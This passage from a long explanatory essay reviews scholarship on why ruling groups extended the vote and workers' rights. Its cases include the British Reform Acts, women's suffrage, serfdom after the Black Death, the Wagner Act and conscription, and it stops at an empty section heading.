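Dasgupta and Ziblatt used a statistical method to find the dates when the yield shifted most, without choosing the events in advance. The first was 27 July 1830, when revolution broke out in Paris, and the next was in October, as the Swing riots spread. The yield fell once the first results of the 1831 election came in. They conclude that unrest set off the rise and political deadlock then made it worse. In 1867 deadlock mattered more than unrest.

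This is good evidence that investors took the danger seriously in 1831 and 1832. But they did not decide on reform, and they may have feared a long constitutional crisis more than an uprising. Events abroad also affected bonds. Dutch bond yields rose by 78 percent around 1848, compared with 20 percent in Britain around 1832, although the Netherlands had no violent revolution. Fear is also a weaker explanation for British reform as a whole, since Parliament extended the vote again in 1884 while investors were calm.

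Dasgupta and Ziblatt also looked at the Chartists, a mass movement that demanded votes for all men. Bond yields rose during the Chartist campaigns of 1842 and 1848, as they had before the Reform Acts, and fell again when the campaigns failed. In 1848 the government met the Chartists with soldiers, cannon and 85,000 special constables. Investors seem to have thought repression would restore order just as well as reform would. So a threat could be big enough to alarm the bond market without winning the vote. If Cox and colleagues are right, the settlement of the 1830s helped build the police forces that the Chartists then faced.

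Britain had also had many earlier riots that did not lead to reform. Cox and colleagues counted mentions of riots and of parliamentary reform in newspapers from 1750 onwards, and found no relationship between them in the eighty years before the reform crisis. The corrected Acemoglu–Robinson model can accommodate this, since it allows an elite to put off reform more than once.

### Revolutions in other countries

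Aidt and Jensen compare many countries to see whether reforms tend to follow threats, and they treat revolutions elsewhere in Europe as the threat. In March 1848, for example, the king of Denmark offered a liberal constitution as revolution spread across central Europe.

They count an event as a revolution if at least two armed groups with substantial popular support controlled important parts of the state for a month or more. Their main tests use 16 major events between 1820 and 1938, usually giving more weight to those closer to the country being studied. Some tests track the share of men with the vote in 12 Western European countries, and others track the timing of reforms in those countries and in a broader sample of up to 21.

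One extra revolution somewhere in Europe raised the share of men who could vote in the average country by almost two percentage points in the short run and about 30 points in the long run. It also raised the odds of a major reform that year by 75 percent. Because reforms were rare, the chance of one remained low. If a country had a 4 percent chance of reform in an ordinary year, a 75 percent increase in the odds would raise it to just under 7 percent. The effect was stronger in countries nearer to the revolution. It was weaker in more unequal countries, which fits the theory, in which the rich of very unequal countries prefer repression.

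Revolutions may have spread democratic ideas as well as fear, so Aidt and Jensen counted the influential liberal and radical writers from each country, using a list of some 370 people. The number of writers had no clear effect on voting rights, and the effect of revolutions remained. But a count of writers is a crude measure of what people believed, and it would miss a sudden change of mood in a year like 1848. Aidt and Jensen can also control for anything that affected all of Europe in a particular year, but this removes most of the variation in their measure of revolutions. Even so, when they use distance from the revolution, they find an effect of about the same size, though with less certainty.

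Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* covers more of the world. It examines 348 extensions of the vote and, according to Treisman's *Democracy by mistake* (2020), finds that they were more frequent after political unrest. Przeworski measured unrest directly, by counting riots, strikes and demonstrations, but the data limited these tests to the period after the First World War. Aidt and Jensen point out that this measure can mislead, because the same political crisis might cause both strikes and reform even if neither caused the other. Przeworski also mostly compared unrest and reform without adjusting for other factors, so that he could include as many cases as possible. His results therefore show that the pattern is widespread, while Aidt and Jensen's are better evidence of causation, but only for Europe.

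Aidt, Leon and colleagues report a similar result for sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. Droughts led to riots, and those riots raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. This estimate also depends on the assumption that drought did not weaken governments in other ways.

They also quote an objection by the economist Roger Congleton, who points out that European governments generally adopted liberal reforms through existing constitutional procedures, often without a revolt beforehand, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing. The first point does little to weaken the threat explanation, which is about reforms that prevent revolts. The second, which the Chartists illustrate, is more serious.

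### Where the threat was frequent

These tests can show whether threats lead to reform. Acemoglu and Robinson also predict that a constant threat wins people money but not the right to vote. That is a better test of their specific theory, since most other explanations would not predict it.

Germany is their main example. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor, introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and old-age pensions in 1889. He had banned socialist organisations in 1878 and hoped insurance would draw workers away from socialism. This fits the idea of social spending as a concession, although payments and repression are alternatives in the model and Bismarck used both.

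The timing fits less well. German men had been able to vote for the national parliament on equal terms since 1871, so workers got insurance after the vote rather than instead of it. Acemoglu and Robinson could reply that this vote was worth little, because the parliament could not appoint ministers. Prussia, the largest German state, also weighted votes in its own elections by how much tax people paid. But it is also hard to call the German workers' movement a constant threat when the insurance schemes began, since the Social Democrats won only about 6 percent of the vote in 1881 and gained their great strength later. In Aidt and Jensen's wider sample, higher social spending went with a narrower franchise, as the theory predicts, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

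Russia offers a better test, because its government made the same reform everywhere at once. In 1864, three years after freeing the serfs, it created elected district assemblies and divided their seats between landowners, townspeople and peasants. The peasants' share varied from district to district. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018), Dower and colleagues compared this share with the frequency of peasant unrest in the preceding years and found that peasants received fewer seats where unrest had been more frequent.

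The model predicts this result, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the government simply gave most to the people who frightened it most. Records of unrest are incomplete, and unrest may have had causes that also affected the allocation of seats. Dower and colleagues therefore based their estimates on differences in unrest that they could trace to the number of serfs and to religious divisions. But districts with many serfs also had many serf owners, who may have secured more seats for themselves for reasons unrelated to unrest.

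Dower and colleagues also found that redistribution in the years after the reform did not follow the pattern the commitment argument requires, which counts against the model. The Russian government may therefore have given restless peasants fewer seats for a simpler reason, such as not trusting them with power. The assemblies were also local bodies under an autocratic ruler who could change their rules, so seats in them were a much weaker guarantee than a vote for a sovereign parliament.

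### Rulers who did not mean to give way

In all these explanations, rulers chose reform because they preferred it to the alternative. Treisman doubts that they usually did. He examined 316 episodes of democratisation since 1800, using eight definitions of the term, and read historians' accounts of each. He judged on a five-point scale how well each episode fitted five theories of deliberate choice, including the threat of revolution, and whether the rulers' mistakes had contributed.

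At least one theory of deliberate choice probably fitted 22 to 39 percent of the cases, depending on the definition. Mistakes probably contributed in 67 to 85 percent. Some rulers underestimated their opponents, like Louis-Philippe of France, who neither compromised nor used force until it was too late and lost his throne in 1848. Others called a vote that they expected to win, as Augusto Pinochet did in Chile, or started a war that they lost. Unrest was common before democratisation, but few cases fitted the rest of the Acemoglu–Robinson account, in which rulers give the poor the vote, redistribution increases and the protests die down. Treisman also cites an unpublished study by the political scientist David Art, who examined whether fear of revolution helped cause 16 Western democratisations. He found significant evidence that it did in only two cases and ambiguous evidence in three more.

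Treisman studied only cases in which democracy emerged, so he cannot show that mistakes make it more likely. Rulers who held on to power may have made just as many, and he makes no general causal claim. Mistakes are also hard to identify in hindsight. Treisman defines a mistake as choosing an option when a better one was available, given the real probabilities at the time, and he accepts that a reasonable gamble can fail. Some of the failures he attributes to misjudgement may have been such gambles, like the refusals that sometimes end in revolution in the corrected Acemoglu–Robinson model.

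Mistakes and pressure can also work together. Louis-Philippe's misjudgement brought him down only because people in the streets of Paris were ready to take advantage of it. In up to 49 percent of Treisman's cases, the old rulers were forced out and their successors introduced democracy. Popular leverage may have been essential in many of these, but the vote was not a concession, because the old rulers were no longer in power to concede it.

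## Votes given for the givers' own advantage

A ruling group that faces no threat may still widen the vote because it expects to do better with more voters. Suppose a struggling golf club admits women because their subscriptions would pay for a new roof. Nobody has threatened the club, and its members end up better off than if women had never asked to join. An elite that makes a concession, by contrast, ends up worse off than if the excluded group had stayed quiet. The two kinds of reform are hard to tell apart in practice, partly because a reform often benefits one section of the elite at another's expense.

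### The Conservatives and the Act of 1867

Britain's second Reform Act passed amid both party rivalry and street protest. In 1866 a Liberal government proposed lowering the annual rental value that entitled a man to vote in the towns from £10 to £7. The Conservatives, led in the Commons by Benjamin Disraeli, joined dissident Liberals to defeat the bill, and the government resigned. The Conservatives took office with 290 MPs against 360, and in 1867 they passed a bill that extended the vote further than the one they had defeated. It gave the vote to most male householders in the towns, provided that they paid local taxes. The electorate rose from about 1.4 million to 2.5 million, or about one man in three according to Carlisle's *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*.

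Himmelfarb, in *The Politics of Democracy* (1966), called the Act's history "meandering, purposeless, fortuitous". She explained it by party advantage and gave little weight to popular pressure. She argued mainly against "Whig" historians, who believed the ruling classes had wisely adapted to social change, but also against Harrison, whose *The 10th April of Spencer Walpole* had described a government losing its nerve. Early in 1866, the Liberal bill before Parliament stirred so little agitation that its opponents mocked the government for failing to interest the public. After the bill fell, the Reform League, a largely working-class body that wanted votes for all men, called a meeting in Hyde Park. The police shut the gates, the crowd pushed down the railings, and skirmishes went on for three days. The home secretary, Spencer Walpole, accepted the League's offer to restore order itself.

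Harrison also found signs of alarm in official papers. That winter ministers commissioned a confidential memorandum on how soldiers could lawfully help the police, and the War Office drafted a bill to clarify the matter. Trade was bad, cholera had returned, and the League was asking its London branches for men to act as "peace protectors". Harrison thought the working class had reached the point where it was "safe to concede its enfranchisement and dangerous to withhold it".

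In May 1867 the government banned another League meeting in the park and then let it go ahead. Harrison treats this as a rehearsal for giving way on reform. Himmelfarb replies that ministers had changed their minds about the meeting at least two days beforehand, and had decided on their reform concessions long before. If she is right about the dates, the May meeting cannot have caused the reform. Her reply does not rule out that the events of July 1866, or the large demonstrations that followed in Glasgow, Leeds, Birmingham and Manchester, helped to cause it.

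Saunders, in *Democracy and the Vote in British Politics, 1848-1867* (2011), finds each side partly right. Governments of both parties had been proposing reform since 1852, but the bills failed because MPs could not agree on whom to admit. The League's campaign kept Parliament from putting the question off again, but MPs decided the terms. Disraeli wanted to end his party's reputation for distrusting the people, and saw that another Liberal reform act would entrench it.

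Acemoglu and Robinson object that the Act was a poor way for the Conservatives to win votes. It increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the towns, where the Liberals were strong, and by only 45 percent in the counties, where Conservative landowners had influence. The Conservatives lost the 1868 election. But a party can also benefit from a reform by controlling its details. Disraeli minimized the transfer of seats from the counties to the towns, and Carlisle cites the historian K. Theodore Hoppen's view that Disraeli wanted to make Conservative voters count for more. Similarly, in 1907 Sweden's Conservatives passed votes for all men in elections to one chamber of parliament, a year after a Liberal government had failed to, but kept votes weighted by wealth for the other.

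In *Democratizing from Within*, Basu, Boix and colleagues (2022) used 300 Commons votes on the franchise between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what share of men each MP thought should vote. In 1839, for instance, when about 19 percent of men had the vote, 46 MPs supported a Chartist petition for votes for all men and 235 opposed it. The midpoint between 19 percent and nearly everyone is 59 percent, so Basu and colleagues infer that the supporters wanted a franchise wider than that and the opponents a narrower one. From the 1840s to the 1910s, Liberals wanted a franchise more than 50 percentage points wider than Conservatives did, other things being equal. Liberals had more to gain from a wider franchise, since poorer voters were likely to prefer them.

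By these estimates, the Conservatives' views hardly changed for most of the century. The MPs who passed the 1867 Act do not seem to have come to like a wide franchise, although the method assumes that each MP held the same view throughout his career and so would miss a sudden conversion. Basu and colleagues doubt that the hope of winning new supporters was enough to produce reform. They think politicians extended the vote only when keeping people out had become harder than including them. That seems right for 1867, since without the agitation Disraeli might have let the question drop for a few more years. But the crowds did not ask for household suffrage or the protection of county seats, which came from a minority government that needed Liberal votes and wanted the credit.

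### Sewers instead of favours

Lizzeri and Persico describe an elite that gains from new voters whichever party those voters support, because a larger electorate changes what politicians offer to win elections. Suppose a country has 100 people with £1 each, and only 50 of them can vote. A sewer system would cost the whole £100 and be worth £3 to each person. One party promises to build it. The other promises to tax away everyone's £1 and give slightly more than £3 in cash to each of 33 voters. Those 33 prefer the cash, so the second party wins, and the other 17 voters get nothing.

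If all 100 people can vote, the £100 still buys only 33 of them, which is no longer a majority, so the second party does better to promise sewers too. The 33 favoured voters are about as well off as before, and the other 17 original voters gain £3 each. Any original voter unsure of being among the favoured therefore has a reason to want the wider vote. The new voters help the elite here simply by making a majority too expensive to bribe.

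The result depends on the value of the sewers. If they were worth more than £4 a head, politicians could not win a majority with cash even if only the 50 voted, and the elite would get sewers without sharing the vote. If there were nothing worth building, newcomers would only take a share of the money, and in Lizzeri and Persico's full model the elite then oppose reform unanimously. At values in between, some of the elite lose from reform in that model, because the voters whom politicians court most do well out of patronage. A majority of the elite can still favour a wider vote once public works become valuable enough.

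Lizzeri and Persico think this happened in Britain as its cities grew. In the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32 and came back three times by 1867, and the rich could not escape it by living in another part of town. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell over the century, from about 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent. This fall fits poorly with the idea that elites extended the vote as a promise to redistribute, although Lizzeri and Persico point out that legalising strikes probably raised wages, which would not show in the budget.

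Spending changed after the reforms, but the elite may not have extended the vote for that purpose. Basu and colleagues interpret the same facts the other way round, with politicians enfranchising particular groups for electoral reasons and those groups then asking for public works. Lizzeri and Persico do have evidence that some reformers in the 1830s wanted to curb patronage, but they do not claim that this was the only motive.

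### A propertied class that fears the state

Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that people who have money but no control over the government push for a wider electorate. Industrialisation makes manufacturers, merchants and professionals rich while an older landed class still decides on taxes and laws. The new rich worry that this government, which is not accountable to them, will overtax them or seize what they own, and they fear this more than they fear poor voters. Ansell and Samuels therefore expect democracy to follow rising income inequality, which is a sign that such a class is growing, and to come more slowly where a few families own most of the land.

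Lizzeri and Persico report a similar argument about ancient Greece from the economists Robert Fleck and Andrew Hanssen. Farmers will not invest much in land that a dictator may take from them. Sharing power makes his promise not to take it believable, so everyone can end up richer, and democracy should be more likely where farming needs heavier investment. The ruler gains from sharing power here, but only because his subjects can decline to invest.

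The theory explains why manufacturers wanted votes for themselves, as in 1832, better than it explains why they would share votes with workers. Acemoglu and Robinson find little sign that the British middle classes wanted to share them, apart from a few radical MPs. Lord Elcho, a leader of the dissident Liberals, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". Estimates by Basu and colleagues also count against the theory, since MPs of either party in the most unequal constituencies wanted a franchise 10 to 20 percentage points narrower than those in the most equal ones. But these estimates compare constituencies within Britain, while Ansell and Samuels make a claim about countries.

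### Why men gave rights to wives

Women's rights are the hardest case for any theory that governments grant rights to prevent revolt. No government expected women to overthrow it, and women belonged to rich and poor households alike. Acemoglu and Robinson accept this, and argue that social values could decide whether women got the vote because their votes would not move much money from rich to poor. But a right that costs the elite little is also easy to grant for party advantage, so its low cost does not show that values were responsible.

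Married women gained legal rights before they could vote. In England, a husband owned his wife's wages and most of her personal property until Parliament let wives keep their earnings in 1870 and gave them control of their property in 1882. Many American states passed similar laws. In *Women's Liberation* (2009), the economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt ask why an electorate of men would give up this power.

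In their model, a man would like full control over his own wife. He would also like his daughter to have some protection from her husband, and his children to marry well-educated people. Mothers with more say at home spend more on their children's schooling, so he benefits when other men's wives have rights. Since the law treats all wives alike, he has to choose between power over his wife and the benefits of rights for other women. When schooling adds little to earnings, he keeps his power. As industry makes skills more valuable, the benefits grow until most men vote to give it up.

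In support, Doepke and Tertilt point out that the reforms in England and the United States came as schooling spread and birth rates fell, and that public debate shifted towards the interests of children. The timing also fits other explanations, since women were organising for these laws in the same decades. A father who wants his daughter to be safe is acting out of care for her, which is not quite self-interest, though he need not think that women in general are entitled to anything. The argument works because every man with a daughter has a stake in the excluded group, whereas slave owners, for example, mostly had no such stake in the people they enslaved.

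### Why politicians gave women the vote

Teele's *Forging the Franchise* (2018) treats parties as the main actors in women's suffrage in Britain, France and the United States. Politicians in office rarely want to change the electorate that put them there, but they become interested when they face serious competition and think they can win the new votes. The size and alliances of the women's movement help persuade them. A movement made up only of rich women may prefer a property requirement for voting, which only one party will like. Teele therefore pays attention to alliances between suffragists and workers, who often distrusted each other.

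In Britain before the First World War, the vote depended on property. Giving it to women on the same terms would have enfranchised mainly widows and single women with money, and Liberal leaders expected them to vote Conservative. Giving it to all women would have meant giving it to all men, which Conservatives opposed. So a majority of MPs could favour women's suffrage in principle while neither party's leaders wanted any particular bill. In 1912 the largest suffrage organisation, the National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies, began to raise money and campaign for Labour candidates. Teele argues that this alliance gave the Liberals an electoral reason to reconsider.

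Lizzeri and Persico cite a finding by the economist Lawrence Kenny that women's suffrage came earlier in US states where women were a smaller share of the population. In their interpretation, existing voters have to share less with new voters when there are fewer of them. Women's scarcity may also have given them leverage, if thinly settled western states hoped the vote would attract them. Kenny's comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

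### Britain in 1918

The 1918 Act gave the vote to women over 30 who met a modest property test or were married to men who did. Possible explanations are suffragette militancy, women's work in the war, and the parties' calculations.

The militants smashed windows, burned letter boxes and bombed a house belonging to Lloyd George, then chancellor of the exchequer. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that this did not amount to a revolutionary threat, but their point is not quite decisive, because a campaign can put pressure on a government without threatening revolution. The parliamentary record gives less support to the idea that such pressure won women the vote. A limited women's suffrage bill passed its second reading by 255 to 88 in 1911, and a similar one failed by 222 to 208 in March 1912, weeks after a wave of window-smashing. Some MPs gave the damage as a reason for changing sides, though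 Irish MPs also turned against the bill to protect their own plans for home rule. The militants stopped when war broke out in August 1914, almost three years before the Commons approved the women's clause by 385 to 55 in June 1917, though MPs may have feared that they would start again.

Gratitude for war work is a poor explanation for the terms on which women got the vote. Many of the women in the munitions factories were young and single, and the age limit excluded them. France also had women in its arms factories, but its Senate refused them the vote in 1922. Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden gave women the vote between 1915 and 1921, even though they had stayed neutral in the war.

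The war did make a reform bill unavoidable. Men lost their place on the register if they moved away, so millions of soldiers could not have voted. Basu and colleagues conclude that the war persuaded previously reluctant MPs, mainly Conservatives, to accept votes for all men, probably because the consequences of excluding them had become worse. They did not study women's suffrage, and found that Conservatives in particular often voted differently on the two questions. Once all men were to have the vote, the Liberal objection to a bill for propertied women lost most of its force. A coalition government also meant neither party would get sole credit or blame.

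Electoral arithmetic best explains the age limit. Britain had more women than men, so equal terms would have made women the majority of voters. With the limit at 30, about 8.4 million women got the vote, making up roughly two in five voters. Conservatives could also expect older, mostly married women to be cautious. But arithmetic does not explain why 255 MPs had already voted for the principle in 1911, when there was no war and their leaders saw little advantage in it. Fifty years of petitions and argument had probably convinced many of them. That conviction made a majority possible, and the war and the parties' interests determined when women got the vote and which women got it.

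### What the newcomers had to bring

Most of these mechanisms depend on the excluded group having something that the givers want. In party competition, that is votes. Workers and women could offer votes whether or not anybody needed their labour, but only because the parties were already competing in elections whose results the losers would accept. In Ansell and Samuels's account, the rising class can withhold taxes and investment, so its case is close to withdrawal leverage.

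In Lizzeri and Persico's model, new voters need no power beyond the vote itself, because their numbers make bribery expensive. But the elite must also want something it cannot buy for itself. If the rich of Victorian London could have kept cholera out of their own houses at a reasonable price, they would have had less reason to share power in order to get sewers. In Doepke and Tertilt's model, husbands gain from women's influence on the next generation's skills, and that gain shrinks if skills no longer raise earnings. A father's concern for his daughter would remain, because it does not depend on her usefulness to him, but it extends only to people the powerful already love.

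## Leverage from being needed: scarce labour, strikes and mass armies

Votes are useful only to politicians who compete for them. But almost every ruler needs people to grow food, make goods and fight, so workers and soldiers can have leverage even without elections. Their leverage is easy to misjudge because it is not the same as the value of what they produce.

Suppose a haulage firm pays two drivers £150 a day each. One brings in £400 a day and would take one day to replace. The other brings in £200 a day on a remote route and would take 20 working days to replace. If the first driver leaves, the firm loses one day's profit, or £250. If the second leaves, it loses £50 a day for 20 days, or £1,000. The second driver can therefore demand more, despite bringing in less.

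The drivers' alternatives matter too. If a rival firm would hire the second driver tomorrow at the same wage, leaving costs her nothing. If she would spend 60 working days without a job, she would lose £9,000, and her employer has good reason to doubt she will leave. Withdrawal leverage thus depends on how costly it is to replace people and on what they can do instead. Their productivity matters only because it affects how much an employer loses while the job is unfilled. Workers can also gain leverage by organising that none of them has alone, since a port can replace one docker within the hour but not all of them at once.

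### After the Black Death

The plague that reached western Europe in the late 1340s killed at least a third of the people in many places, making labour scarce. In England, Parliament ordered workers in 1351 to accept the wages they had earned before the plague, but wages rose anyway, and by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared. In much of eastern Europe, where the population also fell, landowners later bound peasants to their estates more tightly than before, in what historians call the second serfdom.

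In *The Causes of Slavery*, Domar (1969) explained why scarce labour might lead to serfdom. Suppose land is free and anyone can grow ten sacks of grain a year on a plot of their own. Nobody will work for a landowner for less than ten sacks, and an extra worker adds only about ten sacks to the harvest, so the landowner gains nothing by hiring. If the law binds workers to his estate, he can leave them five sacks each and keep the rest. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three.

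His main example is Russia. From the late fifteenth century the Moscow government fought long wars and rewarded its fighting men, the servitors, with land because it could not pay them from taxes. After it began to conquer the Volga region in 1552, many peasants left the centre for better soil. The magnates could attract those who remained by offering privileges and protection, so they favoured free movement. The servitors could not match these offers and pressed the government to stop peasants from leaving. The peasants had been free before 1550, but a century later they were serfs.

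Domar admitted that free land leads to serfdom only if a government is willing to bind people to the land. Otherwise it produces family farms, as in the American North. He also admitted that England after the plague did not fit his theory. He wondered whether landowners had turned to sheep, which need few workers, but wool exports fell from 12 million pounds in weight in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400. He fell back on the political explanation that the plague probably hit some estates harder than others. Landowners who had lost most of their peasants would have wanted to attract peasants from other estates, so landowners had no common interest in laws against moving.

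### The value of labour and the chance to leave

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2011) accounts for both outcomes by separating what workers are worth to an employer from what they could get elsewhere. In its model, an employer first decides how much to spend on coercion, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or friendly courts. He then offers the worker a wage that she receives if the work succeeds. If she refuses, she suffers the coercion, which reduces her payoff by g, before escaping to her best alternative, worth ū. Refusing therefore leaves her with ū − g, and the employer needs to offer her no more than that.

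A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work, and that effort determines the probability *a* that the work succeeds. Each extra pound of coercion lets the employer cut the wage by a pound. He pays the wage only when the work succeeds, so this saves him *a* pounds on average. He therefore adds coercion until the last pound of it costs him as much as it saves.

Suppose imposing £g of coercion costs the employer g²/20. The last pound costs him g/10, so he chooses g = 10a, where a is the success rate he wants. For a success rate of 50 percent he uses £5 of coercion, and for 80 percent he uses £8. A worker whose alternative is worth £20 ends up with £15 in the first case and £12 in the second. So when the crop becomes more valuable and the employer wants more effort, the worker is worse off. Free workers often share in the gains when their employer does well.

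A worker with a better alternative gets more if she leaves and suffers less coercion if she stays, because her effort costs the employer more and he settles for less of it. A coerced worker therefore gains from skills she could use elsewhere, but she can lose by becoming more useful only to her current employer. She may even have reason to sabotage his equipment.

Labour scarcity can increase or reduce coercion. With fewer workers there is less grain, so its price rises and employers gain more from coercing people. But wages in the towns also rise, so workers have better places to escape to. Coercion increases if scarcity raises the value of workers' output more than it improves their alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think western European peasants gained mostly because they could leave for something better, while eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western demand kept grain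 prices high. They call this explanation plausible rather than proven, and they leave out how landowners get governments to help them.

There is some evidence that scarce labour can lead to more coercion when workers cannot easily leave. Until 1875, British employers could prosecute workers who left before their contracts ended, and research cited by Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggests that employers used the law more when they needed workers more. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes a study of more than 11,000 Bohemian serf villages in 1757, which found that lords generally extracted more forced labour where there was more land per worker. These villages shared the same laws, so differences between governments cannot explain the result.

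### American union rights

A strike costs an employer money, but governments make labour law, and they may have different reasons to give way. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, or Wagner Act, banned unions run by employers and gave a federal board the power to enforce workers' right to organise. The act was a sharp change, because American governments had often used police and soldiers against strikers.

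Goldfield (1989), in *Worker Insurgency, Radical Organization, and New Deal Labor Legislation*, argues that strikes and radical organisers severely limited what politicians could do. Skocpol and Finegold debate this with him in *Explaining New Deal Labor Policy* (1990). They give most weight to the liberal Democrats who gained seats in Congress in 1934 and to the failure of the National Industrial Recovery Act, President Roosevelt's 1933 programme for reviving industry. They think policy depends on the government's own abilities as well as the pressure on it. Their earlier work compared the short-lived industrial programme with a farm programme that began the same spring and lasted. The Department of Agriculture already had experienced administrators, whereas the government had few people who could run an industrial recovery.

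Goldfield replies that protest influenced the 1934 election, and that the Wagner Act was already certain to pass when the Supreme Court struck down the recovery programme. The Senate passed Wagner's bill on 16 May 1935, eleven days before the ruling, which supports his second point. But Blanc, in *Revisiting the Wagner Act & its Causes*, points out that the programme had lost most of its support over the previous year, and this loss could have influenced Congress without the ruling.

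Blanc also argues that the timing of the strikes fits poorly with Goldfield's account. Senator Wagner's first bill failed in the summer of 1934, during a huge strike wave. His second passed in 1935, when fewer workers were striking and most of the previous year's organising drives had failed. The government had met the strikes of 1919 with repression, even though a larger share of the workforce struck that year than in any year of the 1930s and, on Blanc's figures, the main radical organisations had about 122,000 members, compared with about 45,000 in 1934.

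These comparisons show that strikes were not enough, but they don't show that strikes were unnecessary. Blanc thinks that the Act needed both strikes and friendly politicians, and that Roosevelt's 1933 labour policy encouraged workers to strike. Moody, in *Worker insurgency and the New Deal*, gives workers more credit. He contrasts the 2.6 million people who struck in 1933 and 1934 with the 103,714 who voted in elections held by the government's labour boards.

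The government's conduct also affected strikers' leverage. In 1934 dockers in San Francisco and lorry drivers in Minneapolis won partly because officials held back from repressing them. In Toledo, where the National Guard had already killed two people, the governor refused to reopen a car-parts factory under military protection, and the strikers won. The year's largest strike, in textiles, failed in the South, where the authorities were more hostile and at least fourteen workers died. So strikers could win when the state left employers to find and protect replacements themselves.

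Eidlin's *Why Is There No Labor Party in the United States?* (2016) finds a similar difference between the United States and Canada. Workers and farmers protested in both countries during the Depression. Roosevelt's Democrats offered them policies and drew many into the party, while Canada's two main parties responded with coercion. The protests made governments respond, but the parties' interests did much to determine how. Once Roosevelt wanted workers' votes, a strike could put pressure on his government even though it needed the strikers' output less than their employers did. Hulden, who studied labour's testimony to Congress, concludes that political allies mattered greatly but were not enough unless workers also had power outside elections.

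Politicians gave workers this right, but employers, who opposed the Act, bore most of its cost. It therefore looks more like a concession by politicians to their voters than by employers to their workers. The right also strengthened the leverage that had helped to win it, because employers could no longer legally dismiss people for joining a union. Bismarck's insurance laws, by contrast, gave German workers money without making it easier to strike.

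### The Bolshevik revolution and the working day

In 1919, while American officials were breaking strikes, several European governments limited the working day to eight hours. Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, attribute reforms like these to fear of revolution. They argue that the 1917 Bolshevik seizure of power in Russia gave workers elsewhere more hope of success and made their rulers take radical talk more seriously.

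Rasmussen and Knutsen first use archives to follow the perceptions of Norway's elite from 1915 to 1924. They then compare countries, judging how credible the threat of revolution was in each by its links with the Comintern, which the Bolsheviks founded in Moscow in 1919 to spread revolution. One such link was having representatives at the Comintern's first meeting. Countries that faced a greater threat by this measure expanded their social policies further than others did. The policies included shorter hours and payments to workers, and some of the differences between countries lasted for decades.

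The measure has the advantage that the governments concerned could see it. In *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, a shorter account in Broadstreet, Rasmussen and Knutsen say that a threat is credible if the opposition is strong enough to mount a challenge, has an ideology compatible with revolution, and gives the elite clear signs of both. Sending delegates to Moscow was one such sign. But the movements that sent delegates may also have been better at organising strikes or winning votes, and either could have brought reform without any fear of revolution. The change after 1917 and the evidence from Norway make fear a more likely explanation, but the comparison between countries cannot rule out the others.

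Threat leverage and withdrawal leverage also combined in Norway. Hydro's *1919 the 8 hour day*, a company history, describes workers in the industrial town of Notodden setting up councils on the Russian model. About 2,000 people marched there on May Day for the eight-hour day. The same workers could stop production or join an uprising, so their employers had two reasons to give way. Norway was neutral in the war, which makes gratitude to soldiers an unlikely explanation for the concession. Norwegian men had also had the vote since 1898, so the threat of revolution could apparently win workers something that two decades of voting had not.

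### Votes and taxes in return for soldiers

Governments that need mass armies cannot easily refuse their soldiers' demands, since they cannot replace a whole generation of young men. In the 1950s the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that societies become more equal when a larger share of the population takes part in war. His argument fits France's extension of the vote to poorer men in 1792, Britain's to nearly all men in 1918, and the United States' lowering of the voting age to 18 in 1971, when men of that age were liable for service in Vietnam.

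The dates fit the argument much less well in other countries, where governments conscripted soldiers for decades without giving them much say in return. Prussia introduced universal military service in 1814 but held no elections for a Prussian parliament until 1848. Russia extended conscription to all classes in 1874 and first elected a national parliament in 1906. Japan began conscription in 1873 and gave all men the vote in 1925.

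Acemoglu and Wolitzky's argument suggests that when a government badly needs soldiers, it has more reason both to offer them rights and to punish those who refuse to serve. Conscription makes refusal harder, since a man who will not serve faces prison or worse. Soldiers have the most leverage when the government depends on volunteers, or when so many men resist that it cannot punish them all.

Where men already had the vote, they could use it to refuse conscription. Australians rejected conscription for overseas service in referendums in 1916 and 1917. In Canada, the government wanted to win the 1917 election so that it could enforce conscription, so it gave the vote to women with close relatives serving in the forces and took it from many naturalised immigrants born in enemy countries. The army did not need these women as soldiers, but the government expected them to support sending more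 men, so it changed who could vote for party advantage rather than as part of a bargain with soldiers.

Muscovy's need for soldiers had an even worse effect on people's rights, because it led to peasants losing their freedom. More than 300,000 men were reportedly under arms during one of Ivan the Terrible's wars. The government needed its servitors to fight, and they used that leverage to gain control over the peasants who fed them.

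The evidence is stronger for taxes. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared taxes on the rich in some twenty countries over two centuries. They found that top rates rose most in countries that mobilised mass armies, and that extending the vote had little effect by itself. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Countries that stayed out of the First World War raised theirs much less.

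Scheve and Stasavage think that people came to see high taxes on the rich as fair compensation, because the poor were giving their lives in war while some of the rich were profiting from it. British trade unionists called for the "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. Wars are expensive, but the need for money does not explain why governments took so much from the rich in particular, when they could also have raised taxes on everyone.

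If they are right, soldiers' sacrifices gave reformers leverage and also a good argument that could convince people whom no soldier had threatened. Fear of revolution may also have contributed, since taxes on the rich rose in the same years as the revolutions in Russia and Germany. And fairness did not persuade governments to reward everyone who served. More than 350,000 black Americans served in the First World War, but southern politicians, who controlled the vote and did not need these men as the army had, still kept most black citizens in their states from voting afterwards.

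### When withdrawal leverage fails

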